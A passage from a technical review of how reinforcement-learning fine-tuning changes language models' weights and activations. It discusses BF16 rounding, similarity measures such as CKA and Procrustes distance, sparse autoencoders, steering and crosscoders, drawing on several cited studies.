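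The result can also jump when the activations vary by nearly the same amount along two directions. With k = 1, if the two variances change from 1.01 and 1.00 to 1.00 and 1.01, the leading direction switches and the angle is 90 degrees, even though the activations have barely changed. Repeating the calculation for several values of k would reveal such a jump. Nguyen and colleagues also compare how much the activations vary along their main directions in each model. This comparison detects stretching, which the angles can miss, but does not detect rotation.

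Orthogonal Procrustes distance is the distance that remains between two models' points after one set is rotated as a whole to fit the other as closely as possible. Unlike a direct comparison, it ignores rotation, as CKA does, but it gives less weight than CKA to the largest directions. In the BERT deletion experiment, it detected the damage after Ding and colleagues had deleted about 85% of the components, when accuracy had fallen to 70%.

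### Do the scores follow behaviour?

A useful measure should register changes that affect what a model can do, and no others. Ding and colleagues tested whether measures do this on several collections of BERT models. In each collection, they took the most accurate model or layer as a reference, measured every other one's distance from it, and checked whether larger distances went with larger differences in accuracy. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 would mean that ranking the models by distance and by accuracy difference gives the same order. PWCCA is a version of CCA that gives more weight to the directions that matter most in the original activations.

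| What varied, and the accuracy measured | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and pretraining seed, sentiment probe | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Deleted components and pretraining seed, sentiment probe | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed, misleading sentence pairs | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Both seeds, antonym test | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Both seeds, number test | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

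The third row comes closest to a comparison before and after RL, because all 100 models started from the same pretrained checkpoint. They learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another through supervised fine-tuning, with different random choices in each run. They did about equally well on ordinary sentence pairs, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on pairs in which shared words suggest the wrong answer. Distances between the models' activations on ordinary sentences predicted some of that difference, so comparing activations can help detect changes that don't show up in the usual test scores.

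Even with a correlation of about 0.5, a model can have large drift and little change in behaviour, or the reverse. The correlations in the last row are weaker still, near zero. BERT is also much smaller than current language models and does not write answers token by token, so the measures may rank differently for RL-tuned models. Procrustes distance is worth adding to CKA because its results were more consistent, but none of these measures is accurate enough to use alone.

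### The choice of text, layer and token

Shenfeld and colleagues measured CKNNA on random Wikipedia paragraphs unrelated to the fine-tuning tasks. This suited their question of whether learning a task disturbs the rest of the model, but it can't show how much the model changed on the task itself. Measuring that requires problems like those in training, along with answers written by each of the two models, because much of what RL rewards happens in the answer.

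Groups of texts can differ in unintended ways. In Nabi's first version of the comparison, mathematics problems were so much longer than factual questions that length alone separated them almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 where 0.5 is chance. Choosing texts of similar length reduced that score to 0.66, but a classifier that used only the words in the text still scored 0.99. The direction Nabi tracked through RL may therefore reflect vocabulary as much as reasoning.

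Fine-tuning can change some layers much more than others. Griffiths and Musolesi trained small language models from scratch, then fine-tuned them, without RL, on identifying who did what to whom in a sentence. Early layers stayed similar to those of the pretrained model, while CKA fell to between 0.25 and 0.49 in deeper layers. An average over all layers would hide this contrast. Taking the best score over layers, as studies of unrelated models sometimes do, is also risky, because *From Plato to Aristotle* warns that trends can depend on that choice. Plotting the score for every layer is more informative than either.

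A change made in layer 5 can persist in the residual stream up to layer 20, even if training left layers 6 to 20 untouched, so a layer-by-layer plot doesn't show where the change began. To locate the source, a researcher can give layer 20 of both models the same input vectors and compare what each adds to the residual stream. The researcher can also compare the two models' weights at each layer.

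The last token of the prompt is a convenient place to compare activations because both models have processed the whole question and neither has started to answer. A comparison there gives little information about later tokens, and the amount of change can also differ among those tokens. Bangera and Gupta's probes detected a change at the final answer token but hardly any during the reasoning steps.

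Averaging over tokens can hide a change confined to a few positions. Suppose RL changes the activations at 20 positions of a 1,000-token answer, each by as much as the length of the original vector, and leaves the rest unchanged. If the 20 changes point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel, and the average activation moves by only √20/1,000, or about 0.4%, of a typical vector's length. Averaging the sizes of the changes avoids this cancellation and gives 2%, but a 2% change at every position would give the same result. The largest changes and the share of positions where the change exceeds a threshold would distinguish the two cases. This matters particularly for RL because its effect on predictions is concentrated at a small share of positions.

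Using each token as a separate data point avoids the averaging but can exaggerate the sample size. Neighbouring tokens share most of their context, so 100 answers of 1,000 tokens each contain much less independent information than 100,000 unrelated texts. Researchers should estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole answers rather than individual tokens.

### Controls

A drift score means little without a comparison, because any training changes the weights, and nearly any change in the weights alters the activations. As with KL, both models must process the same text in the same software, and comparing the base model with itself should show no change. The other controls help identify the cause of a measured change.

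Comparing an RL model with an SFT model of the same accuracy tests whether the drift is particular to RL. Shenfeld and colleagues matched accuracy in this way, since a model that has learned less will usually have drifted less. Nguyen and colleagues used public checkpoints, which are harder to match. One of their SFT models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, was trained from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mixed data, while two of their RL models were trained from that distilled model on mathematics or code problems. These SFT and RL models therefore differ in starting point and data as well as training method. The best design starts both runs from the same checkpoint, uses the same prompts and compares several points along each run.

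A second RL run with a different random seed separates changes the reward favours from those that happened by chance. The new seed changes the order of the problems and the answers the model samples. Suppose each run moves a vector by one unit from the base model. If the two changes are unrelated, they will be nearly at right angles in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the tuned vectors will be about 1.41 units apart. If the tuned vectors are only 0.3 units apart, the cosine between the changes is 0.955, so the runs made almost the same change. That would be much better evidence of a systematic effect than a large drift in a single run, although both runs could still share a side effect of the training method.

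A researcher could judge the size of RL's effect on activations by comparing it with the effect of changing one word. This would involve running the base model on the same answer twice, changing only the opening word, and measuring how far the activations move at the later tokens. The two openings should have the same number of tokens so that later positions line up. If RL moves the activations less than the word change does, its effect is within the range that ordinary changes of context produce. It may still be important, since a single opening word had a large effect on accuracy in the study by Zhang and colleagues.

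Researchers can use random noise to test whether the size of the drift merely reflects the size of the weight change. For each weight matrix, they replace the difference between the tuned and base models with random numbers of the same total size, then measure the activations again. They repeat this with several sets of random numbers. If RL produces much more drift than the noise, its weight changes must act together in a way that random ones do not. If it produces less, the weight changes may be in directions to which the network is less sensitive.

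Ordinary noise spreads over all the weights in a matrix, but the RL update may be concentrated in a few. Randomly flipping the signs of the actual weight changes is a stricter test, because it preserves the size and position of every change. Both tests need enough numerical precision, because BF16 would round away many small changes and the noise would no longer match the size of the RL update.

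## How far do weights and activations move, and in which layers?

Weights are the easiest part of a network to compare, because each weight in the base model has a counterpart in the RL-tuned model, and subtracting one from the other gives the exact change. Activations also depend on the text, the token and the layer, and published results range from almost no change to a very large one.

### Does RL change only a few weights?

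Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) argued in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* that RL changes only a small fraction of a model's weights, while SFT changes most of them. If that were a property of RL, researchers could look for its effects in only a small part of the network.

Shenfeld and colleagues also saw sparse updates in their own runs, but traced them to the BF16 number format. When they repeated the training in float32, a 32-bit format with much finer steps, the models performed identically and the updates were no longer sparse. They give no percentages for this comparison.

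Rounding can produce the effect because neighbouring BF16 numbers near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, so any update smaller than half of that, 0.00006, rounds back to the old value. Shenfeld and colleagues used learning rates of 0.00001 to 0.00005 for RL, and their optimiser, AdamW, usually moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate at each step. If the software stores the weights only in BF16, a weight of 0.02 would not change even after a thousand updates in the same direction. A weight of 0.0001, whose neighbours are only 0.0000005 away, would change every time. Rounding therefore affects which weights change as well as how many, so a pattern in their location may come from the number format rather than the reward.

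Training software can avoid this loss by keeping a float32 copy of the weights, in which small updates add up. But if the developers then publish the model in BF16, the final weights are rounded, so a weight that looks unchanged in the published checkpoint may have moved by too little to show.

Rounding can also make updates that differ only in size appear to differ in how many weights they change. Suppose training changes every weight by a normally distributed amount. If the standard deviation is half a BF16 step, about 68% of the weights round back to their old values. If it is ten times larger, only about 8% do. So if SFT moved every weight ten times as far as RL, the SFT update would look dense and the RL update sparse.

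The sparsity is still real in a BF16 model, since those weights are unchanged in the model people run. But the float32 result shows that RL can reach the same performance without sparse updates, so they are not essential to RL.

The contrast between RL and SFT is less clear in public checkpoints. Nguyen and colleagues found that between 45.5% and 79.9% of weights were unchanged in four RL-tuned models, compared with 2.8% and 69.5% in two SFT models, so the ranges overlap. In the only RL and SFT models that shared a starting point, Qwen3-8B-Base, 79.9% of weights were unchanged after RL and 69.5% after SFT. In a separate toy experiment on handwritten digits, they made some digits much rarer than others in pretraining. The more uneven the data, the fewer weights RL changed afterwards and the longer the network took to learn the rare digits.

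*PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) compared RL with mid-training, an extra stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that uses higher-quality text on mathematics, code and science. The study used seven base models of 3 to 24 billion parameters and about 27 billion tokens of mid-training text. Mid-training changed over 90% of the weights, while RL changed about 5%. Most of RL's changes came in the first 200 to 400 steps, which fits the early growth of features that Du and colleagues saw in a much smaller model.

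RL changed the same share of the weights whether or not mid-training had come first, but benchmark scores were very different. With mid-training, the average score on six reasoning benchmarks rose from under 12 to between 29 and 42. When Runwal and colleagues applied RL directly to the base models, most improved far less, and scores on the AIME competition problems stayed near zero. The share of weights that RL changes is therefore a poor guide to how much it improves performance. Rounding might explain part of the similarity in the weights if mid-training leaves their sizes roughly unchanged, because the same learning rate would then push much the same weights past the rounding threshold in both cases.

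A change could also be simple without being sparse, if it acted along only a few directions. The rank of a matrix counts the independent directions along which it acts, and Shenfeld and colleagues found that the weight changes had full rank under every algorithm they tried. The changes could still be nearly low-rank. For example, a change with a strength of 10 along one direction and 0.01 along each of 999 others has rank 1,000, but the first direction accounts for 99.9% of its squared size. Rounding errors alone can give a matrix full rank, so the distribution of strengths would be more informative than the rank.

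### Similarity scores before and after RL

Shenfeld and colleagues compared fine-tuned models' activations with the base model's on random Wikipedia paragraphs, using CKNNA, a nearest-neighbour variant of CKA. Similarity to the base was 0.94 for an RL-tuned model and 0.56 for an SFT model with similar accuracy on the new task. So after RL, paragraphs unrelated to the training task kept mostly the same nearest neighbours.

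They take this as a sign that SFT causes forgetting by disturbing the model's representations. The scores fit that explanation but don't establish it, and in their own digit task the size of the activation change didn't reliably predict forgetting. The SFT score may also depend on training settings, because Joshi and colleagues found that gentler SFT causes much less forgetting. A single score for each model doesn't show which layers changed.

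PRISM also found very little change. Runwal and colleagues used ordinary CKA to compare mid-trained models before and after RL, and got scores above 0.998 for three models on three kinds of input text. The models included ordinary transformers and hybrids that also use Mamba layers, which carry information forward in a running summary instead of looking back at every earlier token as attention does. The effect of mid-training on CKA varied from model to model. Shenfeld and colleagues' 0.94 comes from a different measure, so the higher PRISM scores don't show that RL changed those models less.

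A CKA of 0.998 can still hide a sizeable change. Suppose a layer has 2,048 coordinates, and the base model's activations vary equally along ten directions. Training then moves each text's activation by 25% of its typical distance from the average. With a large sample of texts, CKA depends on the kind of movement:

| Movement of the activations | CKA |
|---|---|
| The same for every text | 1 |
| Random for each text, spread over all 2,048 directions | 0.9997 |
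| Random for each text, along one new direction | 0.981 |
| Random for each text, along the original ten directions | 0.941 |

A score above 0.998 would rule out the last two changes but not the first two. We therefore can't tell from CKA alone whether RL barely moved the activations in these models or moved them in ways that preserve their main arrangement.

### Is RL only a small step from the base model?

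If a weight change is small enough, researchers can predict its effect without running the new model. They measure how fast each next-token score changes as they nudge each weight of the base model, then multiply by the change in that weight and add up the results:

z_lin = z_base + ∇z · (θ_tuned − θ_base)

Here θ is the list of all weights, z is the list of scores before softmax, and ∇z holds the rates at which the scores change with each weight, calculated at the base model's weights. For a network with one weight w and the score w², the prediction gets less accurate as the step grows. Moving w from 1 to 1.01 gives a true score of 1.0201 and a predicted score of 1.02. Moving it from 1 to 2 gives a true score of 4 and a predicted score of 3.

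Nguyen and colleagues computed this approximation for six public models and measured each tuned model's KL divergence from its approximation. The divergence ranged from 0.042 to 0.125 nats for the four RL models and was 12.7 and 17.9 nats for the two SFT models. They conclude that RL works in the "lazy" regime, in which a network fits new data by using its existing features differently and hardly learns new ones.

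RL and SFT differ in more than the number of weights they change. The linear approximation was least accurate for the SFT model with 69.5% of its weights unchanged.

However, the approximation could have a small error without capturing what RL changed, because the base model may be about as close to the RL-tuned model as the approximation is. Huan and colleagues measured a KL divergence of only 0.084 nats between an RL-tuned model and its base on MATH-500. If the models that Nguyen and colleagues used were equally close to their bases, an approximation with an error of 0.05 nats would be only modestly better than the base model itself. Nguyen and colleagues also found that the approximation's log-probabilities for individual tokens closely tracked those of the RL-tuned model, but the base model's probably would too, since RL leaves most predictions almost unchanged. Reporting the error as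 a share of the RL-tuned model's total divergence from its base would show how much of RL's effect the approximation captures.

The neural tangent kernel offers another test of the lazy regime. It measures how much learning from one text would change the model's output on another. For each text, the researcher computes the gradient, the list of rates at which the output changes as each weight changes. The kernel entry for two texts is the dot product of their gradients:

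K(i, j) = ∇f(xᵢ) · ∇f(xⱼ)

Suppose a network has two weights, and the gradients of its output on two texts are (1, 2) and (2, −1). Their dot product is 0, so a small learning step on one text leaves the output on the other unchanged. If the gradients are (1, 2) and (2, 1), the dot product is 4, and the step changes both outputs. The dot products for all pairs of texts make up the network's kernel. If the kernel stays constant during training, the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features, and the base model's kernel determines which problems it will learn quickly.

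Nguyen and colleagues computed the kernel on 256 texts for the MLP layers of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, before and after fine-tuning. Most of its entries changed very little after RL but much more after SFT.

A nearly constant kernel is also indirect evidence about activations. For one weight matrix and one token from each of two texts, the kernel entry is the dot product of the activations entering the matrix, multiplied by the dot product of the gradients coming back to it from the output. If both dot products barely change, the texts' activations keep nearly the same lengths and angles relative to one another. The calculation doesn't centre the activations, so it can detect a large vector that RL adds to every text's activations, which CKA cannot, though both can miss a rotation.

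Principal angles between the main directions of the activations showed a similar pattern. They were consistently small after RL across the layers of the public models, and much larger after SFT, though most of these models were poorly matched.

The linear approximation began to break down when Nguyen and colleagues extended an RL run on hard mathematics problems from 512 to 2,048 steps. The model got worse at easier problems it had been able to solve, but it solved a steadily growing share of previously unsolved problems within 128 attempts. Internal change may therefore typically be small in short runs on familiar problems and larger in longer runs on difficult ones.

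### Does a direction survive training?

Nabi reports much larger changes in Qwen3-0.6B. Nabi was responding to DiRL, a training method that Xia and colleagues proposed in 2026. DiRL finds a direction in the base model's activations that separates reasoning from memorisation, then uses that fixed direction to guide exploration during RL. If the model's own direction turns during training, the fixed one may no longer separate the two. Nabi tests whether such a direction stays in place, not whether DiRL improves a model's results.

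At the last token of 400 prompts, drift (one minus the average cosine) grew from 0.013 in layer 1 to 0.511 in layer 28, the last, and averaged 0.24 over all layers. The direction from factual questions to mathematics problems instead changed most around layer 15. Its cosine with the corresponding direction in the base model was high in the first layers, fell to 0.17 around that layer, then partly recovered.

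The two measures give different results in the later layers, where the direction recovers while the activations keep moving away, though Nabi treats them as agreeing. This can happen if much of the late drift is common to all prompts, because adding the same vector to every activation can change every cosine without changing the difference between the two groups' averages.

In the middle layers, by contrast, activations can drift only slightly while the direction between two groups' averages turns a lot. Suppose each activation has a length of 100 and the two averages are 10 apart. If training moves one group by 10, at right angles to both its activations and the difference between the averages, the cosine between that group's old and new activations is still 0.995. But the direction between the averages turns by 45 degrees, so the cosine between the old and new directions falls to 0.71.

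Some of the change in direction may arise because the data don't determine the direction precisely. In the base model alone, Nabi compared the direction between the group averages with the direction that a trained probe used. Their cosine averaged 0.85 and was lowest, about 0.73, near layer 15, roughly where the base and RL-tuned directions also differed most. But the cosine of 0.17 between the base and RL-tuned directions, which were found by the same method, is far lower, so this ambiguity probably explains only part of the change.

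Nabi used a custom implementation of the base model and a public GRPO checkpoint that someone else had trained. A larger concern is that this checkpoint may have started from other weights, such as a version with more instruction tuning, in which case some of the drift would come from the earlier training rather than from RL.

The choice of which token to measure may also explain some of the drift in the last layers. The last layer's activation at the end of the prompt determines the first word of the answer, so it has to change if RL has taught the model to open its answers differently, even if activations at most other positions change little. Zhang, Lu and colleagues found such a new opening word in their RL-tuned model. Wikipedia paragraphs rarely include the start of an answer, so CKNNA computed on them would barely detect this change.

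### Are the signals inside the network stronger?

Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* that RL strengthens and diversifies the flow of information through a model. They studied four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters, each made up of a supervised fine-tuned model and a version of it trained further by GRPO, PPO or direct preference optimization (DPO).

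Their method, edge attribution patching, treats the network as a graph, with an edge from each attention or MLP block to every later one. It estimates how much removing each edge would change the model's loss. Removing edges one at a time would take far too long, so it uses a linear approximation:

score = −(gradient of the loss at the receiving block) · (output of the sending block)

"Activation intensity" is the average absolute score over all edges. Zhang, Hao and colleagues measured diversity by the entropy of the score distribution, which rises as the scores become more varied, and by that distribution's kurtosis, which is high when a few edges score far above the rest.

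The table gives their results on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. They cut each answer off at half the average length, or at a tenth of it for Distilled-Qwen because longer answers needed too much memory.

| Model pair | Training added | Change in intensity | Entropy | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math | GRPO | +13% | 0.14 to 0.32 | 402 to 249 |
| Mistral | PPO | +20% | 0.17 to 0.27 | 316 to 218 |
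| Distilled-Qwen | GRPO | +15% | 0.16 to 0.26 | 766 to 560 |
| Qwen2.5 | DPO | −1% | 0.11 to 0.13 | 781 to 673 |

Intensity increased less consistently elsewhere. On the College Math problem set, the DeepSeek-Math model's intensity fell at three of the four cut-off lengths and rose only at the longest.

Zhang, Hao and colleagues attribute DPO's different result to its fixed set of answers, since GRPO and PPO keep sampling new ones from the current model. But they tested only one DPO pair, and its training data also differed from that of the other pairs. Its kurtosis fell in every comparison, much as it did in the RL-trained pairs, so DPO differs clearly from RL in intensity but less clearly in diversity.

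The term "activation intensity" is also misleading, because the score depends on the gradient as well as the activations. Transformer blocks normalise their input, so doubling every block's output would halve the gradients and leave the scores the same. A higher score means that the loss is more sensitive to what the blocks add to the residual stream, not necessarily that the activations are larger.

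Each model's activations were also measured on its own answers, so the two models processed different text. Zhang, Hao and colleagues reduced this difference by using only questions that both models answered correctly and at similar length. Two such answers can still contain quite different reasoning, so some of the change may come from the text rather than the weights. Running both models on both sets of answers with teacher forcing would separate the two effects.

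The result doesn't contradict the high similarity scores, because CKA compares how two models arrange the same texts, while the edge scores compare how sensitive each model's loss is on its own text. The authors suggest that the stronger and more varied signals are linked to RL's better generalisation, though the ICLR version limits this suggestion to mathematics. They did not test the link by changing the edges.

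### A tiny weight change and a large activation change

An informal forum post compares the weights and activations of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct before and after GRPO on made-up arithmetic problems. Accuracy rose from 50% to 89% with sampled answers, and from 69% to 84% when the model always chose the most likely token. Weight matrices changed by about 0.03% of their size on average, and by nearly the same amount in every layer. When the original and trained models read the same correct answers, their activations differed very little at the start of the network but by about 25% of their length at the last layer.

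This run used float32. A BF16 weight has to change by at least 0.2% to 0.4% of its value to round to the next representable value, so a change of 0.03% would usually be lost to rounding. In a sparsity count on a BF16 copy of the model, most weights might have wrongly appeared unchanged by RL.

The experimenter also ran the random-noise control, with noise the same size as RL's change in each matrix. In the deep layers, the noise moved the activations about a hundredth as far as RL did. So the 25% shift is not just what happens when any small disturbance passes through many layers.

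Comparing RL's weight changes with random noise of the same size still isn't a fair test of whether RL has a distinctive effect, because training itself aligns weight changes with the activations. The gradient for a weight matrix is a sum of products, each combining an activation that entered the matrix with a signal propagated back from the output. The resulting update acts most strongly on activations like those that produced it, while noise acts equally on all activations.

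A rough calculation shows how much this alignment matters. For a weight matrix that reads vectors of 1,000 numbers, a change concentrated along the input's direction moves the output about √1,000, or 32, times as far as random noise of the same total size. Effects that point the same way in each of 24 layers add up directly, while random ones partly cancel, which gives another factor of √24, or about 5. Together these give a factor of about 160, before counting any effect of one layer on the next. Strongly aligned updates could therefore produce the observed factor of 100.

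Concentration alone would not have this effect. A change along a single random direction usually overlaps little with the input, and its average squared effect over many random choices is the same as that of noise spread over the whole matrix. The effect varies much more from draw to draw than it does with spread-out noise, so a control of this kind needs many repetitions.

Almost any training by gradient descent, including SFT, produces aligned updates. A better control would therefore train the same model by SFT until its weights had changed by the same amount. Another would run GRPO with the rewards shuffled among the answers, which still trains the model on its own text but removes the link between reward and correctness. If either control also moved the activations by 25%, we could infer little from the size of the change about what RL taught the model.

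In this experiment, a single direction accounted for about 40% to 50% of the activation change in the early and middle layers, and the top five directions together accounted for 60% to 77%. If much of the change along the main direction was the same for every text, RL was acting partly like a steering vector, a constant shift that CKA can't detect. The results come from one run on one small model with an artificial task, so they show only what can happen under RL.

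### Reconciling the large and small changes

In both models with fewer than a billion parameters, activations changed more in later layers. This can happen even when RL changes the weights of every layer by a similar amount, because changes add up along the residual stream. If RL made each layer of a 24-layer network add the same small extra vector, the change after the last layer would be 24 times the change after the first. In the 0.5-billion-parameter model, the relative weight change was nearly the same in every layer.

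A relative change of 25% also looks much smaller on other scales. A vector that moves by a quarter of its length can turn by at most about 14 degrees, so its cosine with the original is at least about 0.97, which is a drift of at most about 0.03 in Nabi's terms. In the worked example above, CKA could range from 0.94 to 1, depending on how the movement varies from text to text. The forum result and PRISM's 0.998 could therefore both describe typical effects of RL.

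Nabi's last layer doesn't fit this explanation. To reach a cosine of 0.49, a vector has to move by at least 87% of its original length, more than three times the change in the forum experiment. Some of the difference could come from the choice of token or from the starting checkpoint, which is uncertain.

The kind of text may also matter, since RL could change a model's activations a lot on arithmetic answers and very little on Wikipedia paragraphs. PRISM's high CKA scores on three kinds of input are some evidence against this, although CKA could miss a shift that all the texts shared. Model size could also explain the different results, since the two largest changes come from models of 0.5 and 0.6 billion parameters, and the small ones from models of 1.5 billion or more. But the studies also differ in training runs and measures. Measuring cosine, relative change and CKA on the same pair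 of models, with both arithmetic answers and Wikipedia text, would separate the effect of the text from that of the measure.

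## What do the changed activations represent, and do they cause the new behaviour?

A drift score measures how much a model's activations changed, but not what the change represents. A 25% shift could come from a new arithmetic skill or from a stronger habit of starting new paragraphs. To distinguish these cases, researchers split activations into features, which are directions in activation space that represent something recognisable, and check which ones RL strengthened or weakened. They then add or remove those features to see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

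### Splitting activations into features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a long list, its dictionary. It has an encoder and a decoder:

f = ReLU(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

Here a is the activation and f lists how strongly each feature is active. ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the reconstruction â adds up the active features' directions, each multiplied by its strength. In the classic form, training minimises

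‖a − â‖² + λ Σ fₖ

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second, the L1 penalty, is a charge for using features.

Suppose the activations have two coordinates and the SAE's dictionary has three directions of length 1, namely (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) equals 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, which gives a penalty of 7λ. It also equals 5 times the third, which gives a penalty of 5λ, so training favours the single feature. Real dictionaries also have more features than the vector has coordinates, because models seem to store more concepts than they have dimensions.

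Two SAEs trained separately on two checkpoints number their features arbitrarily, so feature 700 in one is unrelated to feature 700 in the other. Matching up the features would not fully solve this, because the two SAEs may also split the same activation into different features. If only the first SAE learned the direction (0.6, 0.8), the second would describe the activation (3, 4) with two other directions. A researcher comparing the SAEs would then see one feature disappear and two appear, even though the activation was the same.

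### One dictionary for thirteen checkpoints

Du and colleagues avoid this problem with a method they call Fixed-SAE Track. They saved Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct before GRPO and after every 50 steps up to step 600, which gave 13 checkpoints. They pooled the activations of all 13 at a given layer, trained one SAE on the pool and used it unchanged on every checkpoint. The main SAE has 12,288 features for vectors of 1,536 numbers. It is a TopK SAE, which keeps only the 32 strongest features for each vector instead of using an L1 penalty.

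A feature's drift here is its average activation at the last checkpoint minus its average in the base model. The largest drift of any feature was 0.013 at layers 6 and 13, 0.017 at layer 20, 0.032 at layer 24 and 0.060 at layer 27 of 28. Some of that rise may come from small changes adding up along the residual stream. An appendix table lists drifts of up to 0.81 for single features, with no explanation of the different scale, so the trend across layers is more informative than the values themselves.

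The set of active features also changed gradually. Its Jaccard overlap with the base model's set (the shared features divided by all features in either set) fell from 1 to 0.716. If the two sets are the same size, RL replaced about 17% of the features, which is less than the turnover of about 28% that Du and colleagues describe.

Du and colleagues interpreted the features by looking at the tokens on which each was most active in the model's answers. Features that RL strengthened were most active on arithmetic operators, the edges of LaTeX formulas, paragraph breaks and the starts of reasoning steps. Features that it weakened were most active on the objects and units in a problem and on connecting text. They conclude that short RL mainly changed how the model lays out its reasoning. The operators are a doubtful example of layout, since a model that writes out more of its calculations will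 also use more plus signs. The data are also mismatched, because the SAE learned its features from the last token of each prompt, while Du and colleagues labelled them using tokens in the answers.

Other RL algorithms produced a partly similar pattern. Across four of them, the rank correlation between the features' drifts averaged 0.42 and was positive for every pair. GRPO and REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, overlapped more in the features they weakened most (0.61) than in those they strengthened most (0.28). In the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, many weakened features were active on signs of derailment, such as malformed characters, leaked program code and endless line breaks.

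The individual features depend on the SAE as well as on the language model. When Du and colleagues trained several kinds of SAE on the same activations, the directions of the most strengthened features matched across SAEs with a cosine similarity of only about 0.30, compared with 0.05 for random directions. Still, every kind of SAE showed that formatting features strengthened and problem-content features weakened. Formatting features were also the most strengthened in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

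The main SAE leaves more than half of the variation in the activations unexplained. The unexplained share was 0.521 for the base model and 0.539 for the last checkpoint, which Du and colleagues take as a sign that the dictionary did not degrade during training. But it also means that the study covers less than half of the variation that RL could have changed. Pooling makes new features especially easy to miss. A feature that appeared only in the last two checkpoints would be present in at most two-thirteenths of the training data, so an SAE limited to 32 features per vector might never learn it. The evidence that RL strengthened formatting features is therefore better than the evidence that it did not change how the model represents problem content. Du and colleagues also announce an artificial benchmark for testing whether RL can create new features, but report no results from it.

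### Better reasoning or better formatting?

To test whether the strengthened features affect behaviour, Du and colleagues steered the base model by adding the features' directions to its residual stream at layer 27:

x′ = x + α Σ d_f

where d_f is the direction of feature f and α sets the dose. The table scores the answers with and without the wrapper that the reward required.

| Model | Correct and wrapped | Correct in any format | Wrapper used |
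|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Base, steered, α = 5 | 7.5% | 25.0% | 31.7% |
| Base, steered, α = 10 | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| Base, steered, α = 15 | 11.7% | 20.0% | 46.7% |
| Base, steered, α = 20 | 0% | 0.8% | 3.3% |
| After RL | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

At a dose of 10, the steered base model matched the RL-tuned model, while steering along random directions did not produce the same peak. The paper's confidence intervals imply 120 test problems. If so, steering raised the number of answers that were both correct and wrapped from 6 to 23, and RL raised it to 21. Counting correct answers in any format, the base model had 33, the steered model 40 and the RL-tuned model 37. These differences are too small to interpret. The abstract's statement that steering recovers about 80% of RL's gain doesn't fit these figures, because the steered model is slightly ahead on every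 measure.

So in this short run, steering reproduced RL's main effect, making the model wrap its answers more often. In the longer run, the model used the wrapper 98.3% of the time, and accuracy in any format rose by about 11 points. Du and colleagues attribute the earlier plateau to a learning rate that had decayed almost to zero. If the test again had 120 problems, the accuracy gain is 13 more correct answers. The gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the base model's score is 27.5% in one table and 30.0% in another.

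They also tested whether the base model could already solve problems that it seemed to solve only after RL. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, they found 29 GSM8K problems that the base model got wrong when it always chose the most likely token and the RL-tuned model got right. They then sampled 64 base-model answers to each problem. Of these answers, 23.5% were right, and every problem had at least one right answer. This fits the view that RL raises the probability of existing solutions, at least on school arithmetic. The test is weak, because a problem with a success rate of only 5% would have a 96% chance of getting at least one right answer in 64 samples.

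Worked examples in the prompt raised a base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the 76.0% that the RL-tuned model reached without examples. On the harder MATH-500, they raised it from 36.0% to 45.2%, only about a third of the way to the RL-tuned model's 61.4%. The examples also shifted the features in partly the same way as RL, with a correlation of 0.46.

### Comparing base, SFT and RL models in one dictionary

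A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reads activations from two or more models at once. Each feature has a single strength for a given token, but a separate direction in each model:

f = ReLU(Σᵢ W_encⁱ aⁱ + b_enc)

âⁱ = W_decⁱ f + b_decⁱ

Here i runs over the models. In the version that Shi and colleagues used, training minimises

Σᵢ ‖aⁱ − âⁱ‖² + β Σₖ fₖ Σᵢ ‖dₖⁱ‖

where dₖⁱ is the direction of feature k in model i. A feature that helps to reconstruct only one model's activations should end up with a direction of length near zero in the others. The length of a feature's direction in one model, divided by the sum of its lengths in all of them, therefore serves as an attribution score. With two models, 0.5 means that they share the feature equally and 1 means that it belongs to one of them alone. With three models, an equally shared feature scores a third for each.

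In a study presented at ACL in July 2026, Shi and colleagues trained SFT and RL versions of two pretrained models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B, on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. The RL runs used GRPO without a KL penalty, and the SFT runs used correct solutions from a 32-billion-parameter model. The crosscoders took the middle layer's activations as input, over 400 million tokens of half reasoning text and half general text.

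In every comparison, the models shared most features. The SFT models had many features with scores above 0.8 and some close to 1, while the RL models had few near either extreme. The three-model crosscoder, which puts SFT and RL features on one scale, showed the same contrast, as did a replication on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. However, the SFT runs used a learning rate 50 times higher than the RL runs. Joshi and colleagues found that gentler SFT causes much less forgetting, so some of the contrast may come from the training settings.

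Shi and colleagues also report that the SFT model's most distinctive features stabilised early in training, while the RL model's kept changing. They trained a separate crosscoder for each of five checkpoints and compared the 50 most distinctive features. But they point out that separately trained crosscoders may learn entirely different features. A low overlap between RL checkpoints could therefore come from the crosscoders rather than from the model.

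### Fifty features for generalisation?

The RL models had trained only on mathematics, but they also improved on other subjects. Qwen3-4B-Base, for example, rose from 20.1% to 50.5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. To find the features responsible, Shi and colleagues took the questions that the base model got wrong and the RL-tuned model got right on each of five tests, and selected the features that were more active in the RL-tuned model at the last token. Fifty features were selected on all five tests for the 4-billion-parameter model, and 16 for the 7-billion-parameter one.

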